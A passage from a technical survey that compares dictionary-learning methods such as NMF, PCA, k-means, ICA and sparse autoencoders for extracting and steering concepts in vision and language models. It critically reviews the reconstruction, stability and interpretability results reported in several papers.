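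The other steps closely follow CRAFT. The method uses whole texts or sentences instead of image crops and ranks the concepts with Sobol indices. To find which words activate a concept, it removes each word in turn and measures how much the concept's code decreases. The formula, as printed, fits the code for each concept separately, so removing a word about a lawn could also lower the code for "dog" if the "lawn" and "dog" vectors overlap.

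In one test, the classifier learned only to predict whether a beer review was positive overall. Jourdan and colleagues then looked for concepts that matched passages people had marked as about appearance, aroma, palate or taste. With 20 concepts, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 47.0. The best competing method, a model built to extract such passages, scored 40.9. COCKATIEL had higher recall but slightly lower precision. The researchers used the annotations to pick the best-matching concept for each aspect, so the result shows that such concepts exist in the dictionary but not that an analyst would identify them without annotations.

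On film reviews, removing concepts in order of their Sobol indices lowered the class score faster than removing them in random order. The researchers named the concepts by hand, with labels such as "boring/stupid movie", and acknowledged that someone else might choose different names.

### From photographs to text

Later work on language models usually gives each token its own row, much as DFF does for each grid position. A column of U then assigns a number to every token, and the analyst highlights the tokens with high values in their sentences instead of drawing a heat map. But the highlighted word may not be what activated the concept. The activations at "bank", for example, also depend on the words before it, so people and labelling programs have to read the context.

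Dictionaries for language models have hundreds or thousands of concepts, too many for a person to name, so another language model usually labels each concept from the passages that activate it most. This makes large dictionaries practical, but the results depend on how well that model labels concepts, and often also on how well a model rates the outputs.

### Groups of units in language models

Shafran and colleagues applied semi-NMF to the activations inside MLPs. Each MLP unit has a fixed output vector w_i, and the MLP adds a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + … to the residual stream. A concept vector v over the units therefore has its own output vector, v_1 w_1 + v_2 w_2 + …. The analyst can see which units make up the concept and what they together add to the stream.

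Sparse autoencoders had worked poorly on these activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham et al., 2023) reports many dead concepts in MLPs, sometimes so many that the remaining ones no longer formed an overcomplete dictionary.

The new experiments covered GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B at several depths, from the first layer to the last. The main dataset had only 200 sentences, ten for each of 20 concepts, all written by GPT-4o-mini. Each token gave one row of the activation matrix. The number of concepts in the factorization, k, was 100, 200, 300 or 400. After each update, the algorithm kept the largest 1% of entries in each concept vector, by absolute value, and set the rest to zero. For GPT-2, which has fewer units, it kept 5%.

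In Llama, a limit of 1% gave the best steering scores, but 10% gave better concept detection in some layers, so the claim that 1% is best on both measures is too strong. The starting point had little effect on quality, but starting from k-means took fewer than half as many iterations as starting from random numbers.

For the detection test, a language model labelled each concept based on the tokens that activated it most. The researchers then generated five sentences that fitted the label and five neutral ones, and compared how closely the activations in each set matched the concept vector. For more than 75% of the concepts, the sentences that fitted the label matched better. Public SAEs trained on MLP outputs did about as well, and SAEs with 100 concepts trained on the same 200 sentences did worse.

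Shafran and colleagues trained 252 small SAEs to find good settings, and report that training was unstable with so little data. Semi-NMF is clearly the more practical choice for a few hundred sentences. But SAEs usually train on millions or billions of rows, so this comparison doesn't show which method would be better at that scale.

### Steering with a concept vector

In the second, causal test, Shafran and colleagues gave a model the words "I think that", added a concept vector to its activations, and let it continue the text. They tried seven strengths in both directions, with eight continuations each. GPT-4o-mini rated each continuation from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept and from 0 to 2 on fluency, and the researchers kept the best result for each vector.

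Semi-NMF scored higher than the SAEs in every layer tested. It often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on 72 neutral sentences from the average on 72 sentences about the concept. Human ratings of 50 examples had a rank correlation of 0.8 with GPT-4o-mini's ratings.

The scores were still low. In Llama, the average combined score for concept and fluency peaked at 0.45 out of 2 and was 0.10 in the first layer. For later layers, the labels for all methods came from the words that each vector makes more or less likely, so a vector could more easily produce text that fit its label. The ranking of the methods is therefore more convincing than the scores.

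### Units shared between weekdays

Concepts can share units. When run on sentences about time, the method found a separate concept for each day of the week. All seven concepts shared a core set of units, those for Saturday and Sunday shared additional units, and each also had units that none of the others used.

To test this, they amplified groups of units in GPT-2 Large and measured the change in each day's logit, the score from which the model computes the day's probability. Amplifying the core raised all seven logits by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the units exclusive to Thursday raised Thursday's logit by 4.5 and changed the others by between −1.7 and +0.6. Amplifying the units exclusive to Tuesday raised Tuesday's logit by only 0.5 but lowered each of the others by at least 2.2.

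Here, a unit that responds to every weekday contributes the part that the weekdays have in common, though it would look only loosely specific if studied alone. This suggests that some overlap between concept vectors is useful structure rather than a failure of the factorization, but it doesn't explain units that respond to both cat faces and cars, which have no obvious part in common.

Shafran and colleagues also factorized the concept vectors, reducing 400 concepts to 200, then 100, then 50. This merged specific days into broader concepts, such as Saturday and Sunday into "weekend". CRAFT's recursion instead splits a concept by returning to an earlier layer.

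They then tested whether a merged concept has the effects of its parts, using a broader set of 873 sentences. In Llama, the 50 tokens that a merged concept promoted most included 46% of those its parts promoted, compared with 5% for randomly chosen parts. In Gemma, the figures were 37% and 0%. They call this strong evidence that the hierarchy exists in the model and isn't an artifact of the method. However, the algorithm builds each merged vector from the vectors it groups, so even an arbitrary grouping should produce some overlap. Merging random groups of concepts would be a better control. The weekday experiment is stronger evidence because the core and exclusive units had different effects.

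### Concepts with both pictures and words

Semi-NMF also works on models that combine images and text. In *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024) studied an image-captioning model that connects a vision transformer to the language model OPT-6.7B. Both were frozen, and only the small connector between them was trained to caption images.

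The method factorizes the activations for one word at a time. For "dog", it collects images for which both the model's caption and a human caption contain the word, and takes the residual stream at the point where the model produces "dog". Each image gives one row of the matrix to be factorized. The researchers fitted 20 concepts using semi-NMF with a penalty on the sum of the codes.

Images and words then illustrate each concept vector. The images are the five with the largest codes for that vector. The words are those the vector promotes, found by multiplying it by the matrix that the language model uses to turn its final activations into word scores. For "dog", the concepts included hot dogs, black dogs, long hair, puppies, running, and dogs together with cats. The words make concepts easier to name than in CRAFT, where the analyst has only pictures.

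Parekh and colleagues tested the concepts on new images by using a separate vision-language model to score how well the words of each image's strongest concept matched the image. For "dog", semi-NMF scored 0.610, random words 0.519 and human captions 0.783. A simple baseline, which used the "dog" activations with the largest norms as its dictionary, scored 0.546. For "bus", this baseline beat semi-NMF by 0.667 to 0.634. But semi-NMF's concepts were much more distinct. For "dog", two concepts shared 9% of their words on average, compared with 37% for the simple baseline and 50% for k-means.

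PCA's concepts shared almost no words but matched new images poorly, perhaps partly because of how the procedure assigns words. It selects the concept whose code has the largest absolute value but always takes the words from the positive end of that concept's vector, so an image with a large negative code would receive the words for the opposite end. Semi-NMF avoids this because its codes are never negative.

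In the language model's early layers, the words matched the images no better than random words did. The match improved noticeably between layers 20 and 25 of 32. Most of the results come from layer 31, just before the output, where translating a vector into words is least surprising.

### Regions instead of directions

Semi-NMF still represents a concept as a single direction from the origin. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) instead divides activation space into regions, each with its own centre and a few local directions. It uses a mixture of factor analyzers, a model Ghahramani and Hinton introduced in 1996. The model approximates a curved surface with flat pieces (*Deep Mixtures of Factor Analysers*, 2012).

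For an activation in region j, the model is

a = μ_j + L_j z + noise

where μ_j is the region's centre, the columns of L_j are its local directions, and z holds the amounts of those directions, which can be negative. The noise is independent for each unit. Each region is thus a Gaussian cloud, flattened so that most of its variation lies along a few directions. Training adjusts the clouds to make the observed activations as probable as possible.

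The model then computes the probability r_j that a given activation came from region j, and estimates z for each region. The reconstruction is

a ≈ r_1 (μ_1 + L_1 z_1) + r_2 (μ_2 + L_2 z_2) + …

This is still a product of codes and a dictionary, but the dictionary's columns come in groups. With 8,000 regions, each with a centre and ten local directions, the dictionary has 88,000 columns. An activation that clearly belongs to one region uses 11 of them. K-means is the simplest related method and has centres but no local directions. HU-MCD is closer to this factorization because each of its clusters has a few principal components.

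In the earlier example, where small, medium and large objects lie along one direction, a region centred on the medium ones isolates "medium", which a single flat boundary cannot do. Within each region, the columns of L_j are still ambiguous, because rotating them leaves the model unchanged. The analyst should therefore interpret the local subspace as a whole, not its individual columns.

### What the regions contain

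Shafran and colleagues trained twelve such models, each on 100 million residual-stream activations from Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.1 8B. The models had about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten local directions per region, and were initialized with k-means.

Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National", whose local directions separated sports leagues from government committees. Others were broad, including one for genres of fiction, whose local directions distinguished fantasy from television series and spy stories. As the number of regions increased, most of Gemma's became narrow, while most of Llama's stayed broad even at 32,000. Several neighbouring regions often shared a larger theme, such as emotions. In a sample of 670 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, but only 20% did with all three.

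The decomposition uses one centre and one local offset, whereas an SAE uses many separate concepts. Weighted by length, 96% of the mixture's parts were interpretable, compared with 29% for the SAEs. These figures probably exaggerate the difference. An SAE concept counted as interpretable if its existing description fitted the text. For the local offset, annotators judged whether an activation's nearest neighbours shared something that distant ones lacked, which seems easier to satisfy. The centre also includes whatever all activations have in common, which adds to its length but gives no information about the text.

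### Finding and changing a property

A benchmark with known targets gives better evidence. Each task tests whether a method can isolate the part of an activation that represents a particular property, so that changing this part changes the model's answer accordingly. The percentages below are for Gemma. DAS is a supervised method that learns the relevant subspace directly.

| Property | PCA | SAE | Mixture of factor analyzers | DAS |
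|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |

The mixture beat the SAE on every task in both language models, though PCA beat the mixture on the multiple-choice task in Llama. The mixture was trained without labels for these properties, but a supervised step then selected which centres and local directions to change, as it did for the SAE. When the researchers changed only centres, the results for continent, language and country stayed almost the same, while the multiple-choice result fell from 80% to 39%. The region an activation is in seems to be enough for broad facts about an entity, but the position of an answer depends on differences within a region.

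Shafran and colleagues steered models by moving activations part of the way towards a region's centre. The median score was roughly twice that of SAEs in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, with one layer as an exception. Writing the concept into the prompt still worked better, as did ReFT-r1, a supervised method that learns a steering direction from examples. The mixture probably helps largely because it provides a centre to move towards, since Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) found in *MAXBENCH* that the offset of a subspace from the origin mattered more for steering than the choice of directions within it.

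## How the methods compare on reconstruction, stability and interpretability

Most comparisons so far come from researchers introducing their own method. In *A Holistic Approach*, Fel and colleagues compared three established methods, PCA, k-means and NMF, on the same activations. Fel had led the work on CRAFT, which uses NMF, so they were not entirely neutral, but they chose measures on which any of the three could do badly.

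The comparison used the penultimate layers of three image classifiers (ResNet-50, EfficientNetV2 and MobileNetV2) and ten ImageNet classes, with 16,000 images per class. ImageNet has only about 1,300 training photographs per class, so most of these images were presumably crops.

### Five measures of a dictionary

The table gives the results for ResNet-50. High sparsity is good, and low values are good in the other columns.

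| Method | Reconstruction error | Sparsity | Instability | Change in distribution | Distance from real activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| k-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

Fel and colleagues define sparsity as the share of non-zero entries in the code, but the column must show the share of zeros, because K-means scores 0.95. K-means uses one of its k concepts per image, so its share of zeros is 1 − 1/k, which equals 0.95 when k is 20. If NMF also had 20 concepts, an average image used about 11 of them on ResNet-50, 6 on EfficientNetV2 and 7 on MobileNetV2.

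To measure instability, Fel and colleagues fitted each method several times to different subsets of 1,000 images. They paired the concept vectors from different runs to match as closely as possible, then took the cosine similarity within each pair. Lower values are better in the table, so the figures are presumably 1 minus the average similarity.

The second-to-last column, the change in distribution, is the smallest average distance the original activations would have to move to be distributed like the reconstructions. The last column is the distance from a reconstruction to the nearest real activation. K-means should do well on this measure because each of its reconstructions is the centre of a cluster of real activations.

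On the first three measures, the methods ranked in the same order on all three networks. PCA had the lowest error, as the Eckart–Young theorem guarantees, but NMF's error was only 0.02 or 0.03 higher. K-means's error was 0.09 higher than NMF's. Instability ranged from 0.04 to 0.08 for k-means, from 0.14 to 0.17 for NMF and from 0.38 to 0.43 for PCA. The rankings were less consistent on the last two measures. For example, NMF changed the distribution least on EfficientNetV2, but PCA changed it least on ResNet-50.

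### Is NMF the best compromise?

Fel and colleagues conclude that NMF offers the most appealing trade-off. NMF came second on each of the first three measures, so it is a compromise, but an analyst may not need one. PCA is the better choice if only reconstruction matters, and k-means is better if only repeatability matters. The best argument for NMF is that it reconstructs activations almost as well as PCA and appears to be much more stable.

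That gain is probably smaller than it looks. The cosine of two vectors without negative entries can't be negative, and it is often high even when the vectors are unrelated. If the entries are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the cosine is about 0.75. Two random dictionaries of such vectors would therefore have an instability of 0.25 at most. PCA's vectors have entries of both signs and are perpendicular within each run, so their cosines aren't raised in this way.

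The three-row example shows that instability can be low even when runs group the photographs differently. K-means can merge "dog on lawn" with either "dog" or "lawn", with the same error. One run might therefore return the centres (2, 1.5, 1) and (0, 1, 2), and another (2, 1, 0) and (1, 1.5, 2). The paired centres have a cosine of 0.91, so the instability is only 0.09, about the same as k-means had on ResNet-50.

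PCA may also have been at a disadvantage because the signs of its vectors are arbitrary. Fel and colleagues describe a way of matching components that allows for changes of order, but they don't mention flipped signs. Without a correction, the same component with its sign flipped would count as completely different.

PCA may still be the least stable of the three, since components with similar variances can rotate a lot between fits. But the size of the gap is unreliable without a baseline, such as the similarity between dictionaries fitted to two different classes.

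Fel and colleagues also left sparse autoencoders out of the comparison, except for one in a set of pictures showing the three most important concepts each method found for the class "rabbit". They didn't measure interpretability, and relied on earlier studies with people for the claim that NMF's concepts are easier to understand.

### Why the last layer scores best

Fel and colleagues repeated the measurements at the outputs of four successive blocks of ResNet-50, and the results were best overall at the last one. They take this as support for the usual practice of extracting concepts from a late layer.

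A late layer can score well because it contains less to reconstruct. In the parachute example, the later layer had merged the canopy and the harness, so a single concept vector reproduced both. A single vector would have left a large error at the earlier layer. Activations of one class also cluster towards the end of the network, which makes it easier to find similar vectors in different samples. Dictionaries therefore fit better and repeat more reliably at the last layer, but the concepts there aren't necessarily clearer.

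### How much sparse autoencoders vary

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) filled the gap left by the 2023 table. They trained SAEs on several vision models, including DINOv2, for which ImageNet gives more than 250 million patch activations. They repeated the training four times on the same data, changing only the random seed.

Their stability score uses vectors of length 1 and is

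stability = max over pairings of [cos(v_1, v′_1) + cos(v_2, v′_2) + … + cos(v_k, v′_k)] / k

where v_j and v′_j are paired vectors from two runs. This time, high scores are good, and the pairing can also flip signs. On DINOv2, SAEs with a TopK encoder scored only about 0.5. The results were similar when the researchers changed 5% or 10% of the data.

They interpret this, as a first approximation, as half of the concepts returning in the second run and the other half being new. The average would be the same if every concept found a partial match with a cosine of 0.5. Their example of a rabbit concept with no counterpart had a best match of 0.58. Two random directions in DINOv2's 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.04, so the two vectors were clearly related, though not the same. An analyst can keep the concepts that return and discard the rest if half of them return exactly,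 but she can't rely on any single concept if they all shift.

Ordinary NMF can't handle the negative values in DINOv2's activations, so the researchers used semi-NMF and convex NMF. In convex NMF, each concept vector is a weighted average of real activations. The table compares dictionaries of 2,000 concepts at 90% sparsity. R² is the share of variance the reconstruction captures, and coherence is the largest cosine between any two vectors in the same dictionary.

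| Method | R² | Stability | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with a penalty on the sum of the codes | 83.9% | 0.710 | 0.838 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 | 0.728 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 89.9% | 0.539 | 0.560 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 | 0.999 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 | 0.999 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 | 0.973 |

The ranking by reconstruction is almost the reverse of the ranking by stability. The JumpReLU SAE reconstructs best but is the least stable, and the opposite is true of convex NMF. Only the new method, in the last row, does well on both.

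### Tying concepts to the data

An archetypal SAE builds its concept vectors from points in the data. The researchers first used k-means to reduce the activations to 32,000 cluster centres, c_1 to c_m. Each concept vector is then

v_j = w_j1 c_1 + w_j2 c_2 + … + w_jm c_m

where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the centres. Training adjusts the weights and the encoder but leaves the centres fixed. The relaxed version adds a small correction to each vector, with a limit on its length, because the best vectors may lie slightly outside the hull. With this correction, reconstruction was about as good as with an ordinary TopK SAE.

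An ordinary SAE can place a concept vector anywhere, including in directions that have little to do with real activations. The constraint is meant to prevent this. The mean distance from a concept vector to the nearest real activation (1 minus their cosine similarity) was 0.551 for the TopK SAE and 0.060 for the relaxed archetypal SAE.

It is less clear that the convex hull is what makes the dictionaries stable. Semi-NMF scored 0.925 without any such constraint. The researchers also offer a theorem, which limits the difference between two archetypal dictionaries V and V′. When both come from the same data, the limit is

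‖V − V′‖ ≤ 2√k · ‖A‖

Here ‖A‖ is the size of the entire activation matrix. No weighted average of the activations can be longer than ‖A‖, so even two archetypal dictionaries with nothing in common would satisfy the inequality. The inequality therefore gives no reason to expect two runs to agree.

The researchers also standardized the activations, which normally includes subtracting each unit's mean. After centring, the rows of the three-row example are (0.67, −0.33, −1.33), (−1.33, −0.33, 0.67) and (0.67, 0.67, 0.67). The average of the last two is (−0.33, 0.17, 0.67), which points exactly opposite to the first. With suitable weights, an average of the rows can point in any direction within the plane of the data, and the same is true of centred data in general. The vector may be short, but a larger code compensates. The hull therefore limits only the length of a concept vector, and the stability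 score ignores length.

The starting point is a more likely explanation. In the published code, each concept starts at the cluster centre with the same number. If the four runs shared these centres, they also started with the same dictionary. Vectors that stayed near their starting points would then match between runs and lie close to real activations, as the learned vectors do. Starting an ordinary SAE from the same centres would test this. The same concern applies to NMF with a fixed start from the SVD.

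Redundancy may help as well. A coherence of 0.97 or more can come from a single pair of near-duplicates, but the stable rank covers the whole dictionary. It is the sum of the squared lengths of the concept vectors divided by the square of the dictionary's largest singular value. It would be 1 if the vectors all pointed the same way and 768 if they spread evenly over all of DINOv2's dimensions. It was 141.6 for the TopK SAE and below 7 for semi-NMF, convex NMF and the relaxed archetypal SAE. The researchers see a low stable rank as a sign of structure, such as broader concepts that contain narrower ones. It also means the vectors have a lot in common, which makes it easier to find a good match for each.

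A dictionary whose repeatability comes from the starting point is still useful because it lets two analysts discuss the same concepts, but that repeatability isn't evidence that the concepts are the right ones.

### Two tests with known answers

The *Archetypal SAE* paper also compares dictionaries with directions they should contain. The first test takes the class weights of a classifier's final layer, finds the concept vector that best matches each, and averages how closely they match. With 32,000 concepts, TopK SAEs scored 0.17 on ConvNeXt, 0.31 on ResNet-50 and 0.29 on a vision transformer. The best archetypal versions scored 0.56, 0.62 and 0.50.

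The network certainly uses the class weights, but these weights, like the vectors of a concept bottleneck, are for detecting something rather than reconstructing activations, so a correct dictionary of fur, ears and grass needn't contain the weights for "beagle". The test probably also favours vectors close to cluster centres, because in a well-trained classifier the average activation of a class points in roughly the same direction as that class's weights. Plain k-means would therefore have been a useful baseline.

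For the second test, Fel and colleagues made 12 sets of 2,000 collages. Each collage showed four different objects, such as gems, from a pool of 9 to 20. They passed the collages through a vision model and fitted dictionaries with as many concepts as there were objects in the pool. For each object, they chose the concept and threshold that best predicted whether it was present. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

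| Method | DINOv2 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | 76.8 | 76.2 |
| Convex NMF | 76.5 | 75.8 |
| PCA | 79.8 | 82.9 |
| ICA | 80.9 | 83.7 |
| Semi-NMF | 83.0 | 83.3 |
| TopK SAE | 81.4 | 81.5 |
| Archetypal SAE | 94.8 | 96.3 |

If all objects are equally common, always answering "absent" gives an accuracy of 56% with 9 objects and 80% with 20. Most of the methods are only moderately better than that baseline, and the differences between them are small. ICA beats the TopK SAE on ResNet-50 but not on DINOv2.

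The archetypal SAE scores far higher than the other methods, and this is the best evidence in its favour. But convex NMF also builds its vectors from weighted averages of the data, and it came last, so that constraint alone can't explain the result. The test also evaluates only the codes, so a method could detect every object and still have inaccurate concept vectors.

The paper presents some striking examples from the 16,000 concepts in a relaxed archetypal SAE. One concept responded to the shadows of dogs, and another to barbers but not their customers. The researchers hand-picked these examples and didn't test the concepts on people, so the examples don't show how interpretable the dictionary is as a whole.

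### When people match concepts to pictures

Zhang and colleagues' study for ICE is still the most careful comparison of PCA, NMF and clustering with human participants. They recruited 157 people online and divided them among nine groups, each of which saw concepts from one method and one network. In every trial, participants saw a photograph with one area highlighted and chose the concept that matched it from five candidates, all from the same class and each illustrated by five pictures. Guessing would be correct 20% of the time. Each participant completed five practice trials, then 15 that counted.

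For each class, Zhang and colleagues fitted ten concepts and used the five with the largest weights for that class. The test photographs came from the 10% that activated the concept most strongly, so the concept was clearly present. The table shows the percentage of correct matches.

| Network and photographs | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4 | 66.3 | 37.8 |
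| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6 | 44.8 | 40.0 |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81.1 | 78.6 | 57.0 |

NMF beat PCA by at least 22 points in every comparison (p < 0.001). Its lead over clustering was statistically significant only on Inception-V3 (p = 0.019), where clustering did little better than PCA. On ResNet-50 with ImageNet, the lead was 8 points (p = 0.16 after correction for three comparisons). With about 17 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

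Zhang and colleagues excluded participants who scored below 20%. This probably removed more people from the PCA groups, where scores were lowest. That would have made PCA look better than it was, so the exclusion can't explain NMF's lead.

People didn't notice that PCA's concepts were misleading them. On ResNet-50 with ImageNet, their average confidence was 78.3% with PCA and 77.7% with NMF, although they were right about half as often with PCA. In most cases, they also rated the two methods' explanations as about equally satisfying and complete. Asking people only whether they understood the explanations would have made the methods look about equal.

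Participants also described each concept in one or two words, and the researchers used word vectors to measure how similar the descriptions were. The methods differed significantly only for birds, where the average similarity was 0.70 for both NMF and clustering and 0.59 for PCA. The matching task mainly tests whether people can tell five concepts apart, so people can do well on it without agreeing on what to call each concept.

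The result reverses the ranking by fidelity, where PCA was best and clustering worst. PCA's components can preserve the network's predictions by adding and subtracting patterns that make no sense to a person. The pictures also showed only the positive end of each component, so people could not see what the negative end contributed.

### A language model as judge

For language models, researchers usually replace the human participants with another language model. In 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* used this approach to compare SAEs with PCA, ICA, random directions and single units. A language model wrote a description of each direction from passages that activated it. A model then used the description to predict the activations on other passages, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The comparison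 covered 150 directions from each method.

In the early layers, the SAE's directions scored far higher than the others. By layer 4, the SAE was about level with ICA, and in the final layer it was barely better than the alternatives. The paper is often cited for the claim that SAEs are more interpretable than older methods, but its results support that claim only for part of the network.

More recent results for ICA are better. SAEBench, a public benchmark from 2025, includes sparse probing, a test of how well a classifier can detect a concept from only a few entries of the code. Liu and Han found that ICA was competitive with SAEs on this test across three language models. It consistently beat both PCA and inference-time decomposition, which builds a dictionary from individual activations without training.

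If ICA and PCA keep the same components, a classifier that used every entry of the code would do equally well with either. ICA does better when the classifier can use only a few entries, so ICA must concentrate the information about a concept in fewer directions.

The reason ICA looks better in 2026 than it did in 2023 is unclear. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports, Liu and Han argue that ICA may have done badly before because its classical implementations don't suit the activations of language models. This is plausible, since they had a lot of trouble getting standard FastICA to converge. But the measure also changed, and the 2023 scores may have favoured SAEs. Liu and Han report that SAE concepts tend to respond to isolated tokens, while ICA components often respond to a range of related ones, which are probably harder to capture in a short description.

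### Finding and steering concepts

Another way to avoid judging descriptions is to start with a named concept and test whether a method can detect it or make a model write about it. AxBench, also from 2025, tests both. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, PCA did worse than most other methods, including SAEs, on both tasks. SAEs did worse at detection than a simple linear classifier trained on labelled examples.

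PCA sometimes does better than an SAE. In the earlier results for Gemma, it was clearly better at isolating the position of the right answer in multiple-choice questions. This may be because the questions differ mainly in the property being tested, so much of the variance reflects it.

MAxBench, by Appapogu and colleagues, extends steering to concepts with many members: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. It compares ten methods on four language models. A good method should make the model write only about animals, for example, and about all kinds of animals, not just mammals. To test this, the researchers draw random points s from the region that a method assigns to the concept and move the model's activation a towards each one:

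a′ = (1 − α)a + αs, with s = b + Lz

The number α sets the strength of the change, b is an offset, the columns of L are the method's directions, and z is a list of random amounts. The offset b is the concept's average activation for the methods, including PCA, that describe a concept as a flat region away from the origin. These methods steered more reliably and covered more members of each concept than methods with a single direction or no offset, largely because of the offset. No method consistently did better than writing the concept into the prompt.

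The comparison is weak evidence about whether PCA or an SAE gives the better dictionary. PCA was fitted only to activations from just before words that belonged to the concept, whereas the SAEs were trained on general text and the researchers then picked out the relevant vectors. The SAE also had an offset of zero, and its random amounts came from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. Half of them were therefore negative, although an SAE's codes never are, so a sample was as likely to push the model away from an SAE concept as towards it. PCA's random amounts can be negative too, but its offset is the average activation for the concept, so its samples are centred there.

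### What an untrained network scores

All of these measures need a control, because some structure comes from the inputs and not from what the network has learned. In one such control, CRAFT still produced groups of crops with similar colours when applied to a ResNet-50 with random weights.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar control on language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained SAEs on the activations of models with random weights, and an automated judge rated the resulting concepts about as interpretable as those from trained models. Even a random network produces different activations for different words, so a sparse dictionary can include a vector that responds to only one or a few words, which makes it easy to describe.

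A high score from an automated judge is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found something the model learned. The same may be true of the 2023 comparison, whose clearest results came from early layers, where activations depend most directly on the current word. Steering is a better test of what the model learned, because no added vector can make an untrained model write about animals.

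### What the comparisons held equal

Few comparisons match methods on the number of concepts k, the number of concepts each input uses, and the data used to learn the dictionary. The 2023 table seems to use the same k throughout, but k-means has one active concept per image and PCA has 20. Liu and Han's ICA dictionaries can have no more vectors than the model has dimensions, while SAEs can have many times more. The semi-NMF study of language models used SAEs trained on either far too little data or vastly more than semi-NMF.

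Which method reconstructs the activations better can depend on whether the methods are compared at the same number of vectors or the same number of values per photograph. In the three-row example, two SVD vectors reconstruct the activations perfectly, while k-means with two vectors has an error of 34%. But SVD uses both of its vectors for the dog and for the lawn, while k-means uses one per photograph. If each photograph may use only one number, SVD has only the vector (1, 1, 1), and its error of 43% is higher than that of k-means.

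The archetypal comparison is the best matched of those above, with 2,000 concepts, 90% sparsity and the same activations for every method. But 90% sparsity still leaves 200 active concepts for each image patch, and an analyst would have to read all of them to explain the patch. PCA could also describe each patch with 200 numbers, using a dictionary of only 200 components. The researchers left PCA out because its codes aren't sparse, so it is unknown whether the SAEs reconstruct the activations better than PCA with the same number of active concepts.
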